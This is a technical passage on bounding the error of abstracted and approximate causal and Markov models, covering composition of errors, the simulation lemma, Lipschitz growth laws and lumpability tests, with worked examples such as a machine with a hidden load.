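When a full model is abstracted to a middle model, and the middle model to a simple one, the error between the full and simple models is at most the sum of the two errors. The full model's output distribution, abstracted to the middle level, differs from the middle model's by at most the first error. Abstracting both distributions to the simple level cannot increase that difference. At the simple level, the middle model's abstracted distribution differs from the simple model's by at most the second error. The bound then follows from the triangle inequality.

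Total variation distance has both properties too, so errors measured with it add in the same way. The sum is only an upper limit, since a second step may undo the error of the first. If the low-level model is itself imperfect but we know its distance from reality, we can also use the theorem to add the abstraction error to that distance and get an upper limit on the high-level model's distance from reality, without new experiments.

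### Approximating before or after abstracting

Under the metric-based definition, the order of abstraction and approximation matters. Beckers and colleagues first consider making an exact abstraction and then slightly changing its high-level equations. If the change moves predictions by at most α, the result is a τ-α approximate abstraction of the low-level model. The machine fits this case because all of its error comes from the wrong switching probability.

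The opposite order is less predictable. Suppose someone approximates the low-level model first, with an error of at most α, and then abstracts that approximation exactly. The final error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the abstraction map magnifies an error:

k = max over i and u of (high-level distance) / (low-level distance).

A model of ten water tanks might get each level wrong by up to 1 cm, with the low-level distance defined as the largest error in any tank. If the high-level model records the sum of the levels, the sum can be wrong by 10 cm, so k can be as large as 10. If it records their average, k is at most 1. If it records only whether any tank has overflowed, an error of 0.01 cm may change the answer from 0 to 1, which makes k at least 100 and the limit kα useless.

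Rischel and Weichwald describe the same difficulty for Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A map that doubles the distance between states doubles the error. Errors therefore add without a correction only if no map increases the distance between states. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance need no such condition, because applying a map to two distributions never increases either distance between them.

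Some approximate abstractions are inexact because of how they group variables, even if their equations are the best available. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects X₃. A modeller combines X₁ and X₃ into one high-level variable, which must then be both a cause and an effect of X₂. No acyclic high-level model with these variables can be exact, so the modeller would have to change the grouping to remove the error, and better data on the equations would not be enough.

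### Low error with no information

The easiest way to get an abstraction error of zero is to map every low-level state to a single high-level state. Both routes then always end in the same place, because there is nowhere else to go. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, warn that a program told only to minimise error could choose this useless model. They propose that it should instead minimise

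error + λ × information loss,

where λ sets the importance of keeping information. To measure the loss, they try to reconstruct the low-level distribution from the high-level one by dividing each macro-state's probability equally among its low-level states. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the reconstruction and the original. In their example, a model of stress, smoking and cancer drops stress. The abstraction error is zero, but the information loss is about 0.44.

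Minimising abstraction error can conflict with minimising information loss. Zennaro and colleagues (2023) trained one abstraction to minimise error and another to minimise a related measure of information loss, using the task of predicting a health index from smoking. With the lowest-error abstraction, the low-level and high-level models agreed almost perfectly on the probability of a good or poor index, at 0.607 and 0.600 for non-smokers. The researchers then converted the high-level results back into low-level variables to predict car accidents. The true probability of an accident for smokers was 0.766. The lowest-error abstraction gave 0.341, while the one with the lowest information loss gave 0.680, though its two models agreed less well on health.

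A planner with a stated value can use the expressibility test, which is a more direct safeguard than λ. The one-state model fails this test for any value that can vary, so the planner can reject it before measuring error. Among the abstractions that pass, losing information that is irrelevant to the value does the planner no harm. A penalty on information loss makes more sense for a model that other people will use for purposes not yet specified.

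### Changing environments and lossy groupings

An error measured under one set of background conditions may not hold under another. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* calls the distribution of the exogenous variables the environment, and defines the error over a range of environments as well as a range of interventions. Its learning method averages the error over interventions but takes the worst case over environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the observed one. A radius of zero covers only the observed environment, and a larger radius protects against larger changes.

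The machine's one-step error depends on its mix of loads. If a share p of the loads is heavy, the true switching probability is 0.02p and the one-step error of the high-level model is 0.02 × (1 − p). The model had no error in the records, where every load was heavy. If the owner expects p to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the error to plan for is 0.014, the largest in that range.

For abstraction maps in the form of a matrix, the paper proves a limit on the worst squared error. The limit is the average over interventions of

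(r_H + m + r_L × s)².

Here m is the mismatch in the observed data, r_L and r_H are the allowed changes to the low-level and high-level environments, and s is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If m is 3, both allowed changes are 1 and s is 2, the squared error may rise from 9 to as much as 36. The factor s plays the same role as k above.

In a test on coloured images of handwritten digits with heavy added noise, the robust method had an average error of 48 with the best radius and 215 with the radius suggested by theory. A version that allowed for no change had an error of about 22,200. On data from battery manufacturing, the error fell much less, from 320 to 268 at best, with standard deviations above 140. But in simple simulated systems with little or no noise, the non-robust version was slightly more accurate.

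Xia and Bareinboim deal with groupings that lose relevant detail. Existing definitions require low-level values that share a high-level value to have the same downstream effects, a requirement they call the abstract invariance condition. The two cheap insurance plans violate it because their approval rates differ. Xia and Bareinboim define projected abstractions, which represent the lost detail as an extra random variable in the high-level model. They prove that a high-level model built this way from the full low-level model gives the same answer as that model to every high-level question, including counterfactual ones.

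This agreement holds only if the people carrying out the intervention pick the plan at random, in the assumed proportions. At the company where the model predicts a 74 per cent approval rate for cheap plans, a customer who deliberately picks the worse plan has a true rate of 10 per cent, so the prediction is wrong by 0.64. A planner who can choose the implementation should therefore still use the worst case.

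The lost detail also changes the causal graph. The company affects which cheap plan a customer has, so the high-level model needs a direct arrow from the company to claim approval. In an experiment with coloured digits, Xia and Bareinboim found that with more data, a model with the corresponding arrow kept improving, while a model without it never learned the right answer.

### Combining levels and combining time steps

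The composition theorem concerns levels of description. Simplifying a model three times adds three errors, all over the same stretch of time. A 100-step rollout stays at one level and applies the same one-step model 100 times, so a bound on the error from repeated simplification does not automatically apply to it.

Zennaro and colleagues prove that a high-level model can be perfect on each of two links in a causal chain but wrong about the whole chain. In their counterexample, X affects Z both through Y and directly, but the high-level model includes only the path through Y. Suppose X is a fair coin flip on Monday, Y copies it on Tuesday, and Z is 1 on Wednesday if X and Y are equal. If we set Y ourselves, it equals X half the time, so Z is 1 with probability 0.5. A high-level model in which Y copies X and Z is a fair coin flip therefore passes separate tests of both links. But if we set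 X to 1 on Monday and leave Y alone, Z is certain to be 1, while the high-level model still gives a probability of 0.5.

None of these theorems limits the error per time step. The closest is an inequality that Rischel and Weichwald use to prove their composition theorem. If a process has two stages, g followed by f, and we replace them with approximate versions g′ and f′, then

d(f after g, f′ after g′) ≤ d(f, f′) + d(g, g′).

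Rischel and Weichwald apply this inequality to levels of description, but its stages can also be successive moments. Applying it repeatedly to a one-step model shows that the error in the state at step T is at most T times the one-step error. This works only if the current macro-state determines the probabilities of the next one. That condition fails in the example of X, Y and Z, because Wednesday's result depends on Monday's coin as well as Tuesday's copy.

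## Carrying a one-step error forward to the horizon

The machine's high-level model has a one-step error of 0.01. Adding up the errors over 100 steps gives an upper bound of 100 × 0.01 = 1. This doesn't help the owner predict whether the machine will be working then, because total variation distance can never exceed 1. A better bound depends on what happens to an error after the step in which it arises. The error may persist unchanged, it may fall on probability the model had already misplaced, or the system may shrink or magnify it.

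### Adding up the errors

In *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, Michel and Siegle (2024) prove an additive bound for grouped Markov chains that holds even if the current macro-state does not determine the probabilities of the next one. For each macro-state, they fix a mixture of low-level states in advance. For the machine, the natural mixture is half light load and half heavy load.

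These mixtures let us turn a high-level distribution back into a low-level one, so there are two ways to take a step from any macro-state. We can take the step in the high-level model and then spread the result over the low-level states, or we can spread the macro-state first and take the step in the low-level model. The mismatch is the largest total variation distance between the two results, over all macro-states. For the machine it is 0.01, the same as ε. The bound is

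error at step T ≤ initial error + T × mismatch.

The initial error is the distance between the true starting distribution and the one that the mixtures give. It is zero if the machine starts with a random load, but 0.5 if the owner knows that the first load is heavy. (Michel and Siegle work with the L1 distance, and halving their figures gives total variation.)

To prove the bound, we split the error at step T into the error from step T − 1, carried forward one step by the low-level model, and the new mismatch at step T. The carried error cannot grow, because both distributions go through the same transition probabilities. Each step therefore adds at most one mismatch to the total.

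This calculation uses the mismatch of the worst macro-state at every step, even if the process is rarely in that state. A sharper bound weights each macro-state's mismatch by the probability of that macro-state under the high-level model at that step. For example, if one macro-state has a mismatch of 0.1 and a probability of 0.01, and all the others are exact, the step adds only 0.001.

Michel and Siegle call their bounds the best possible in general, but their proof covers only the first step. It shows that for any grouping with some mismatch, there is a starting distribution for which the error after one step equals the bound. The bound can't stay exact forever, because it eventually exceeds 1, which the error can't do.

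In their experiments, Michel and Siegle looked for groupings with few macro-states and a small mismatch. The algorithm that usually worked best starts with all states in one group and splits groups until the members of each receive nearly the same probability from every group. One test case was an 842-state model of a mobile network in which three devices request capacity for calls. Because the devices are interchangeable, the algorithm could reduce the model to 234 macro-states with no mismatch. A reduction to 123 macro-states had a mismatch of about 0.00095. At that rate, the additive bound is about 0.095 after 100 steps and reaches 1 after roughly 1,050.

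| Model | Low-level states | Macro-states | Mismatch | Mismatch × 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 842 | 123 | 0.00095 | 0.095 |
| Two clusters of workstations | 15,540 | 5,523 | 0 | 0 |
| Two clusters of workstations | 15,540 | 2,537 | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| Gene expression | 43,957 | 30,476 | 0.0030 | 0.30 |
| Predators and prey | 10,201 | 9,972 | 0.0029 | 0.29 |
| Predators and prey | 10,201 | 1 | 0.0046 | 0.46 |

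These figures leave out the initial error, which Michel and Siegle did not compare in their tests. It can be large even when the mismatch is small. In the last row, putting every state of the predator-prey model into one group gives a small mismatch because a uniform distribution over all 10,201 states barely changes in one step. But if we know how many predators and prey there are at the start, the initial error is 0.9999.

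A hundred steps also cover different amounts of time in different models. Michel and Siegle converted all of these models from continuous time to discrete steps. On average, 100 steps cover more than three units of time in the mobile network but only a twentieth of a unit in the predator-prey model. Shorter steps make the one-step error smaller, but the model needs more of them to reach the same time.

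The additive law also requires the reduced model to be a Markov chain. Michel and Siegle allow reduced models with negative numbers in place of probabilities. If the absolute values in a row add up to as much as 1.01, the multiplier after 100 steps rises from 100 to about 170, and after 1,000 steps it is about 2.1 million. Sonnentag, Michel and Siegle (2025) build models of this kind in *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains*. In return, a model with j variables reproduces the low-level distribution exactly for the first j − 1 steps.

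### Why errors in probability level off

The additive bound exceeds 1 because it counts some errors twice. If the model has already misplaced some probability, moving it to a different wrong place at the next step does not increase the total error. Lobel and Parr avoid the double counting by tracking the overlap, the probability that the true and predicted distributions share.

Suppose the overlap is 0.9 at some step. From any given state, the true and modelled next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, which is 0.99 for the machine, so the overlap one step later is at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Simply adding the one-step errors would subtract the full 0.01 and give 0.89. The difference is tiny here, but when the overlap is down to 0.1, the next step can reduce it by at most 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 subtracted under simple addition.

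The overlap starts at 1, and each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of it. After T steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, which gives the saturating bound:

total variation distance at step T ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

The argument holds only if the true process is a Markov chain on the model's states, as the machine's condition is, and ε covers every state and action that may come up. The plan may change from step to step.

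With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99996 after 1,000. While εT is small, the bound is almost the same as simple addition. Solving for T gives the longest horizon at which the error is certain to stay within a tolerance d:

T = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − ε).

An owner can rely on the model for 10 steps if they can tolerate an error of 0.1, or for 68 steps if they can tolerate 0.5. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 steps would require a one-step error of about 0.0001.

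No smaller bound can be derived from ε and T alone. Suppose a machine never stops, but in the model it stops with probability 0.01 at each step and never restarts. After T steps, the model gives a probability of 1 − 0.99ᵀ that the machine has stopped, while the true probability is 0, so the error equals the bound at every horizon.

### Contraction, neutrality and amplification

Many models predict a quantity, such as a temperature or a position, and people want to know how far off the prediction will be. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) measures this error with the Wasserstein distance. For two definite predictions, this is the distance between the predicted states. For two distributions, it is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

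The growth of the error depends on the Lipschitz constant, K. This is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the distance between two states when we apply the same action to both. K plays the same role for time steps as the factor k did for abstraction maps. If the step is random, Asadi and colleagues treat it as a random choice among deterministic functions and use the largest factor for any of them.

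Let Δ be the largest one-step error in Wasserstein distance. At each step, the model stretches or shrinks the error it already has by a factor of at most K and then adds up to Δ:

error at step T ≤ K × (error at step T − 1) + Δ.

An error from the first step therefore goes through T − 1 further steps, while one from the last step goes through none. Adding them all up gives

error at step T ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + ... + Kᵀ⁻¹).

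A cup of coffee that loses a tenth of its excess heat at each step is an example of contraction. Its K is 0.9, because two cups that differ by 1 degree will differ by 0.9 degrees one step later. If the model makes the coffee 0.01 degrees too warm at every step, the total error never passes 0.1 degrees, because at that point cooling removes as much error as the model adds.

A robot moving along a line has K = 1, so each error carries forward without shrinking or growing. If the model overestimates every move by 0.01 metres, the predicted position is 1 metre off after 100 steps.

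A population that grows by 10 per cent at each step has K = 1.1, so it amplifies errors. If the model adds 0.01 animals too many at each step, the extra animals also multiply, and after 100 steps the prediction is about 1,378 too high. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for linear systems like these, in which the model adds the same error at each step.

The table compares the growth laws for a one-step error of 0.01. The first two rows bound total variation distance, and the others bound distances between states.

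| Bound | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Saturating | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| Lipschitz, K = 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lipschitz, K = 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| Lipschitz, K = 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |

K can be the constant of the true system or of the model, whichever is smaller. Choosing a model with a small K for an unstable system does not keep the error small, because Δ has to cover every state and such a model makes large one-step errors. If the true system multiplies the state by 1.1 and the model multiplies it by 0.9, the one-step error is 0.2 times the size of the state, so it stays below 0.01 only for states between −0.05 and 0.05.

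An experiment by Asadi and colleagues fits this trade-off. They trained neural networks to model two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum, and limited the networks' weights to keep K down. They then used each model to train a policy, which they tested on the actual task. An intermediate limit gave the best policies. A loose limit lets errors grow, while a very strict one presumably prevents the network from fitting the system.

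The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because K comes from the worst pair of states. Asadi and colleagues describe a robot on a grid with obstacles. If two robots are on neighbouring squares and one is against a wall, a single move can double the distance between them from one square to two. K is therefore 2. With Δ = 0.01, the bound after 10 steps is about 10 squares, although most moves leave distances unchanged.

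The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A conditional plan can itself magnify errors by choosing different actions in two nearly identical states. If a thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees, rooms at 19.99 and 20.01 degrees may soon differ by much more than 0.02 degrees. To apply the bound to such a plan, we have to compute K for a step that includes the plan's choice of action.

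### Distances in state and distances in probability

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can give very different values for the same error. Suppose a robot moves exactly 1 metre left or right at random, but the model has it moving 1.01 metres. The two sets of possible positions do not overlap, so after a single step the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 metres. Asadi and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue for Wasserstein distance. They add that the KL divergence is infinite unless the two step lengths are equal.

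The total variation distance can also be small when the Wasserstein distance is large. If a model wrongly gives a parcel a 1 per cent chance of ending up 1,000 kilometres away, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance is 10 kilometres.

Total variation distance is at most 1, and any two different states are already 1 apart, so no step can push them further apart. The Lipschitz constant K is therefore never above 1, so errors in probability never amplify. The additive bound is the Lipschitz bound with K = 1, and the saturating bound is tighter than the additive one because it accounts for the maximum distance of 1.

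This does not make total variation a safer measure for unstable systems. If a deterministic weather model gets tomorrow's temperature slightly wrong, the total variation distance is already 1, its maximum, so it cannot rise when the error becomes much larger next week.

The more useful distance depends on how the planner's value changes with the state. Wasserstein distance suits a value that changes gradually, because a small error in the predicted state then changes the value only slightly. If the value can jump between two almost identical states, as when it depends on whether a tank has overflowed, total variation still limits the error in the value, but Wasserstein distance alone does not.

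Asadi and colleagues tested this by generating 100,000 random processes with ten states, each with a random model, and comparing the model's error with the resulting error in value. Wasserstein distance predicted the error in value better than total variation or KL divergence when the states' rewards matched their numbering, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, but it had no advantage when the rewards were random.

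### From states to discounted value

A planner who earns a reward at every step needs to know the error in the discounted total. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 while studying how a learning program should explore. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). If the model's rewards are wrong by at most r and its one-step error is ε, then for any policy

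error in value ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

The usual proof, which Lobel and Parr reproduce, compares the value at one step with the value at the next. The model may get the immediate reward wrong by r. It may also send a share ε of the probability to the wrong states, and each misplaced unit can cost at most the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). Finally, it carries over the error in value from the next step, discounted by γ. Writing E for the largest error in value from any state, this gives

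E ≤ r + γε/(1 − γ) + γE,

and solving for E gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. If the rewards are correct and ε is 0.01 (an L1 error of 0.02), the lemma limits the error to 99. This is only slightly better than the limit of 100 that holds without any model. The bound is weak for the same reason as the additive bound, because the proof lets the model misplace more probability at every step, even after it has misplaced nearly all of it.

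Lobel and Parr repair this with the overlap argument. At step t, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place, and there the rewards differ by at most r. The rest can cost at most 1 per unit of probability. Discounting and adding these errors gives

error in value ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For the same numbers, the limit is about 49.8. The improvement is larger when the planner looks further ahead:

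| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The tight form reduces to the original lemma when both errors are very small, so the lemma is a good approximation when ε is much smaller than 1 − γ. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the original lemma gives a limit of 0.99 and the tight form gives 0.98.

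Lobel and Parr construct a worst case with two states to show that their limit cannot be lowered. The real process stays in the first state forever and earns 1 at every step. In the model, the process moves to the second state with probability ε at each step, then stays there and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the true value is 100 and the model's value is about 50.2, and the error equals the limit.

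The error in this example has the same effect as heavier discounting. A discount factor of 0.99 represents a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the false transition almost doubles that chance. The model behaves as if γ were 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which shortens the average length of the process from 100 steps to about 50.

If the rewards are correct, the largest possible error as a share of the largest possible value is

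γε / (1 − γ + γε).

The long-run error depends on how likely a false transition is compared with the process ending first. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, keeping the error to at most 5 per cent of the largest possible value requires a one-step error ε of about 0.0005 or less.

These limits apply to the value of a given policy. Someone who uses the model to choose a policy may face up to twice the error, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. By this calculation, the chosen policy in the example with ε = 0.01 could be worse than the best one by as much as 99.5.

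For an undiscounted total over T steps, Lobel and Parr give two similar limits. If the rewards are correct, the older method gives εT(T − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. The tight limit is

T − (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε.

With ε = 0.01, the two bounds on the total are 49.5 and 36.6 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps they are 4,995 and 900, so the first is well above the largest possible total of 1,000.

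Lobel and Parr also extend their method to high-level actions that last for several steps, such as leaving a room. Here the error is in the discounted probability that the action ends in each state. These errors can add up across states, so the limit depends on the number of states. With 11 states, γ = 0.99, correct rewards and an error of 0.001 for each state, the largest possible error is 100. The earlier limit was 110, and the new one is 50.

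Discounting can also limit an amplified error, but only up to a point. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, Asadi and colleagues' limit on the error in value is

γΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 9 for K = 0.9 and about 99 for K = 1, where it matches the original simulation lemma. It works only when γK is below 1. For K = 1.1 there is no limit, because the error grows by 10 per cent per step and the discount removes only 1 per cent.

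### Bounds and actual errors

For the machine with a hidden load, the actual errors are far below these limits. After 100 steps, the additive bound is 1 and the saturating bound is 0.63, but the actual error is about 0.06, because the machine keeps stopping and restarting, so its starting state matters less over time. If the owner earns 1 for each working step and discounts by 0.99, the true value is about 66.8 and the model's value is 60.1, an error of 6.7 compared with a tight limit of 49.8. A model may therefore be accurate enough to use even when the limit on its error exceeds the planner's tolerance.

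*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to look for better ways to train models instead of a tighter analysis of the simulation lemma. This is sound advice if we know only the one-step error. But the tight limit is for the worst pair of processes with that error, and knowing more about the process can rule such pairs out.

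A low average error justifies less confidence than a low ε. Suppose a model is exact in 99 states and has a one-step error of 0.5 in the hundredth. Its average error is 0.005, for which the saturating formula gives 0.05 after 10 steps. But if the real process starts in the hundredth state and stays there, while the model predicts that it leaves permanently with probability 0.5 at each step, the actual error after 10 steps is 0.999.

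The one-step mismatch is also a poor predictor of the long-run error. Michel and Siegle show this with a chain of three states that spends a third of its time in each. A modeller groups the first two states and assumes a fixed mixture of them inside the group. If the mixture is half and half, the mismatch is 0.125 but the long-run error is zero. If it is three quarters and one quarter, the mismatch is 0.172 and the long-run error is 0.175. Most of that error lies inside the group, so a planner who cares only about the macro-states would see an error of 0.035.

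Sonnentag and colleagues compared a measure of mismatch with actual errors over much longer horizons. They considered that the sharper additive bound took too much computation to calculate each time their algorithm enlarged a model, so they instead measured the mismatch once, weighted by the model's long-run distribution. In the mobile network with 842 states, this number was visibly correlated with the actual error after 10,000 and 1,000,000 steps, and the same trend held in the other models they tried. They have no proof that the trend always holds, so a planner can use the number to choose between models but not to guarantee a limit on the error at the horizon.

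## Checking whether the discarded detail carries memory

Suppose half the robots in a fleet have slightly large wheels and move 1 centimetre too far at every step, while the other half have slightly small ones and move 1 centimetre too little. A model that ignores wheel size is right on average at each step, but after 100 steps every robot is a metre from its predicted position. If an independent coin flip decided the direction of each error instead, the errors would mostly cancel, and a typical robot would be about 10 centimetres off.

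Abstraction errors often behave like the wheels, because a detail that the abstraction discards at one step is usually still there at the next. The past then helps predict the future even if you know the current macro-state. A robot that overshot yesterday will overshoot today, but you can't tell this from its current position alone. Michel and Siegle point out that the mixture of low-level states inside a macro-state generally changes over time, while a grouped model treats it as fixed.

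### A machine whose load never changes

The machine with a hidden load gets a new load at every step. Suppose instead that a single coin flip at the start fixes the load as light or heavy for good. As before, the machine switches between working and stopped with probability 0.02 under heavy load and never switches under light load. The high-level model still tracks only whether the machine is working or stopped, but it now uses a corrected switching probability of 0.01, the average for the two loads.

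For a machine that starts out working, the model is exactly right about the first step. After T steps, the probabilities are:

- never stopped: ½ + ½ × 0.98ᵀ in truth, 0.99ᵀ in the model
- working at step T: ¾ + ¼ × 0.96ᵀ in truth, ½ + ½ × 0.98ᵀ in the model.

| Quantity | Truth, 100 steps | Model, 100 steps | Truth, long run | Model, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of never having stopped | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0 |
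| Probability of working at the end | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Expected share of steps spent working | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The model fails because the machine's history is evidence about its load. A machine that has ever switched must have a heavy load, so it switches at the next step with probability 0.02. A machine that has worked for 100 steps without stopping probably has a light load, and it stops at the next step with a probability of about 0.0023. The model gives 0.01 in both cases.

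Better data on the switching probability would not help. In the long run, a machine that started out working has a 0.75 chance of working, and one that started out stopped has a 0.25 chance. A Markov chain that switches at random between two conditions can't reproduce both figures, because its long-run probabilities don't depend on where it started.

The load is a conserved quantity, meaning it stays the same as the system runs. Discarding it makes the end-state value and most trajectory values inaccurate. The expected number of switches is still correct, at 1 per 100 steps. But each real machine either never switches or switches about twice per 100 steps, so the variance of the count is twice what the model predicts after 100 steps and 11 times after 1,000.

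A quantity that changes slowly has similar effects over many successive steps. If the machine has a 1 per cent chance of getting a new random load at each step, its probability of working at step 100 is 0.70, still far from the model's 0.57. By step 1,000, both probabilities are about 0.50.

### Why an average one-step test misses the problem

Suppose the owner tests the model on a large fleet in which half the machines are initially working and half are stopped, with loads assigned at random. At every step, 1 per cent of the working machines stop and 1 per cent of the stopped machines restart, exactly as the model predicts. The owner can run the test for years without finding an error, because it averages over the two loads at each step.

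Measuring the one-step error separately for each low-level state reveals the problem. The model's prediction is off by 0.01 for both light and heavy loads, so ε is 0.01. With ε measured this way, the saturating bound holds even though the high-level process has memory, because the model is within ε of the truth whatever happened before. After 100 steps, the bound is 0.63 and the actual error in the probability of working is 0.19. Michel and Siegle's mismatch is also 0.01 here, because it compares distributions over low-level states and so is affected by the fact that only heavily loaded machines stop.

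Interventions can cause further errors by changing the mixture of loads. If every machine starts out working, in the long run a third of the working machines have a heavy load, and about 0.67 per cent of the working machines stop at each step. But a machine that a technician has just repaired has a heavy load, because only machines with a heavy load stop. Its probability of stopping again at the next step is 2 per cent, three times the long-run rate. A model fitted to observations of working machines would therefore overestimate the value of a repair.

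### Lumpability

A grouping of states is lumpable if the grouped process is itself a Markov chain, wherever the low-level process starts. In symbols, the macro-states s must satisfy

P(s(t) | s(t−1), ..., s(1)) = P(s(t) | s(t−1)).

*Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) applies this condition to systems of several components in which an observer sees only the sum of the components' states.

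Nobody can check every possible history, but John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found a condition that requires checking only single steps. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates it, a grouping is lumpable exactly when any two low-level states in the same macro-state have the same total probability of moving to each macro-state.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where a nice day is never followed by another nice day. The weather the next day has these probabilities:

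| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

We can group rain and snow as "bad" weather because a nice day follows either one with probability 1/4. Grouping nice weather with snow fails because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a snowy day with probability 1/4. The first grouping works because rain and snow are symmetric, so swapping them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* gives symmetry as a sufficient condition for lumpability. Symmetry also explains why the interchangeable devices in Michel and Siegle's mobile network could share macro-states without error.

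The machine passes the test if it gets a new load at every step, because its probability of switching next is 0.01 whatever load it has just had. It fails if the load is fixed, because the probability is then 0 from one low-level state and 0.02 from another in the same macro-state.

Some groupings satisfy a weaker condition, weak lumpability, which requires the grouped process to be a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The machine with a fixed load is weakly lumpable because, if it is certain to start with a heavy load, its condition is a Markov chain with a switching probability of 0.02. A planner can trust such a model only for starting distributions that make the grouped process a Markov chain.

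If the test fails, the model can use the last *k* macro-states instead of only the latest one. When a system is *k*-lumpable, these predict the next macro-state as well as the whole past would, but *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) describes such cases as rare. No value of *k* works for the machine with a fixed load, because even if it has been working for the last *k* steps, its chance of stopping still depends on whether it ever stopped before then.

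### Near-lumpability and how to test for it

According to *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008), the lumpability condition never holds exactly in practice. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) therefore uses a relaxed version that lets a chain fall slightly short. We can measure the shortfall by comparing how likely two low-level states in the same macro-state are to move to each macro-state. Let δ be the largest difference for any such pair. It is 0 for a lumpable grouping and 0.02 for the machine with a fixed load.

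No high-level model can have a one-step error below δ/2, because it must make the same prediction for both low-level states. The owner's model reaches this minimum of 0.01. But δ does not measure how long the difference lasts. If each step had a new load, a brief difference in switching probability between loads would average out, while a fixed load produces the same error at every step.

If a low-level model is available, the simplest test is to run it from many low-level states in each macro-state and compare which macro-states they reach next. Finding a good grouping is harder than checking one, because even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup, 2007) gives an eigenvector test to narrow the search.

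Here, an eigenvector assigns a score to each low-level state so that the expected score after one step is the same multiple of the current score, whatever the current state. That multiple is the eigenvalue. A grouping into K macro-states is lumpable if K independent eigenvectors each give equal scores to all the states within each macro-state. Scoring every state 1 always gives one such eigenvector, so a grouping into two macro-states needs one more.

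We can try scoring the machine +1 when it is working and −1 when it is stopped. With a new load at every step, the expected score after one step is 0.98 times the current score, whatever the last load was, so the grouping passes. With a fixed load, the multiple is 1 under light load and 0.96 under heavy load, so the grouping fails.

We can also use eigenvalues to identify what an abstraction should keep. If we score heavy load as +1 and light load as −1, the score has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 because the load is fixed, so it never fades. A quantity with an eigenvalue of 0.99 would lose about 1 per cent of its influence per step and so would still matter after 100 steps.

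An owner with only high-level records can test whether older history improves the prediction of the next step. Among 1,000 working machines that have stopped before, about 20 will stop at the next step. Among 1,000 that have worked for 100 steps without stopping, only about 2 will. If the high-level process were a Markov chain, the expected number of stops would be the same in both groups.

This test can miss a detail that doesn't vary in the records. If every recorded machine had a heavy load, history would make no difference, and the model would seem accurate until someone used it on a lightly loaded machine. The effect may also be hard to see in a single step. Knowing the load adds only about 0.01 bits of information about the machine's next condition, even though it changes the long-run probability of working by half.

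### What information survives at a distance

John Wentworth has proposed abstractions that are designed to predict the distant future and may be wrong about the near future. For a Markov chain, he picks a number of steps m and groups all states that lead to approximately the same distribution m steps later. The resulting model is meant to answer questions about states at least m steps apart.

In his example, a process moves back and forth between states 5 and 6. From 6 it always moves to 5, and from 5 it usually moves to 6 but sometimes stays. Suppose it stays with probability 0.1. The next state then depends heavily on the current one, but because each stay disrupts the alternation, the difference made by the starting state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. After 44 steps it is below 0.01, so a model with m = 44 can treat 5 and 6 as one macro-state.

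This model gives bad short-range predictions. If the process is in state 6 now, it will probably be there again in two steps. But Wentworth's abstraction replaces the intermediate state with a representative of its group, and if that representative is 6, the model predicts state 5 after two steps. A planner can ignore this error when predicting the state 50 steps from now, but not when predicting every step along the way.

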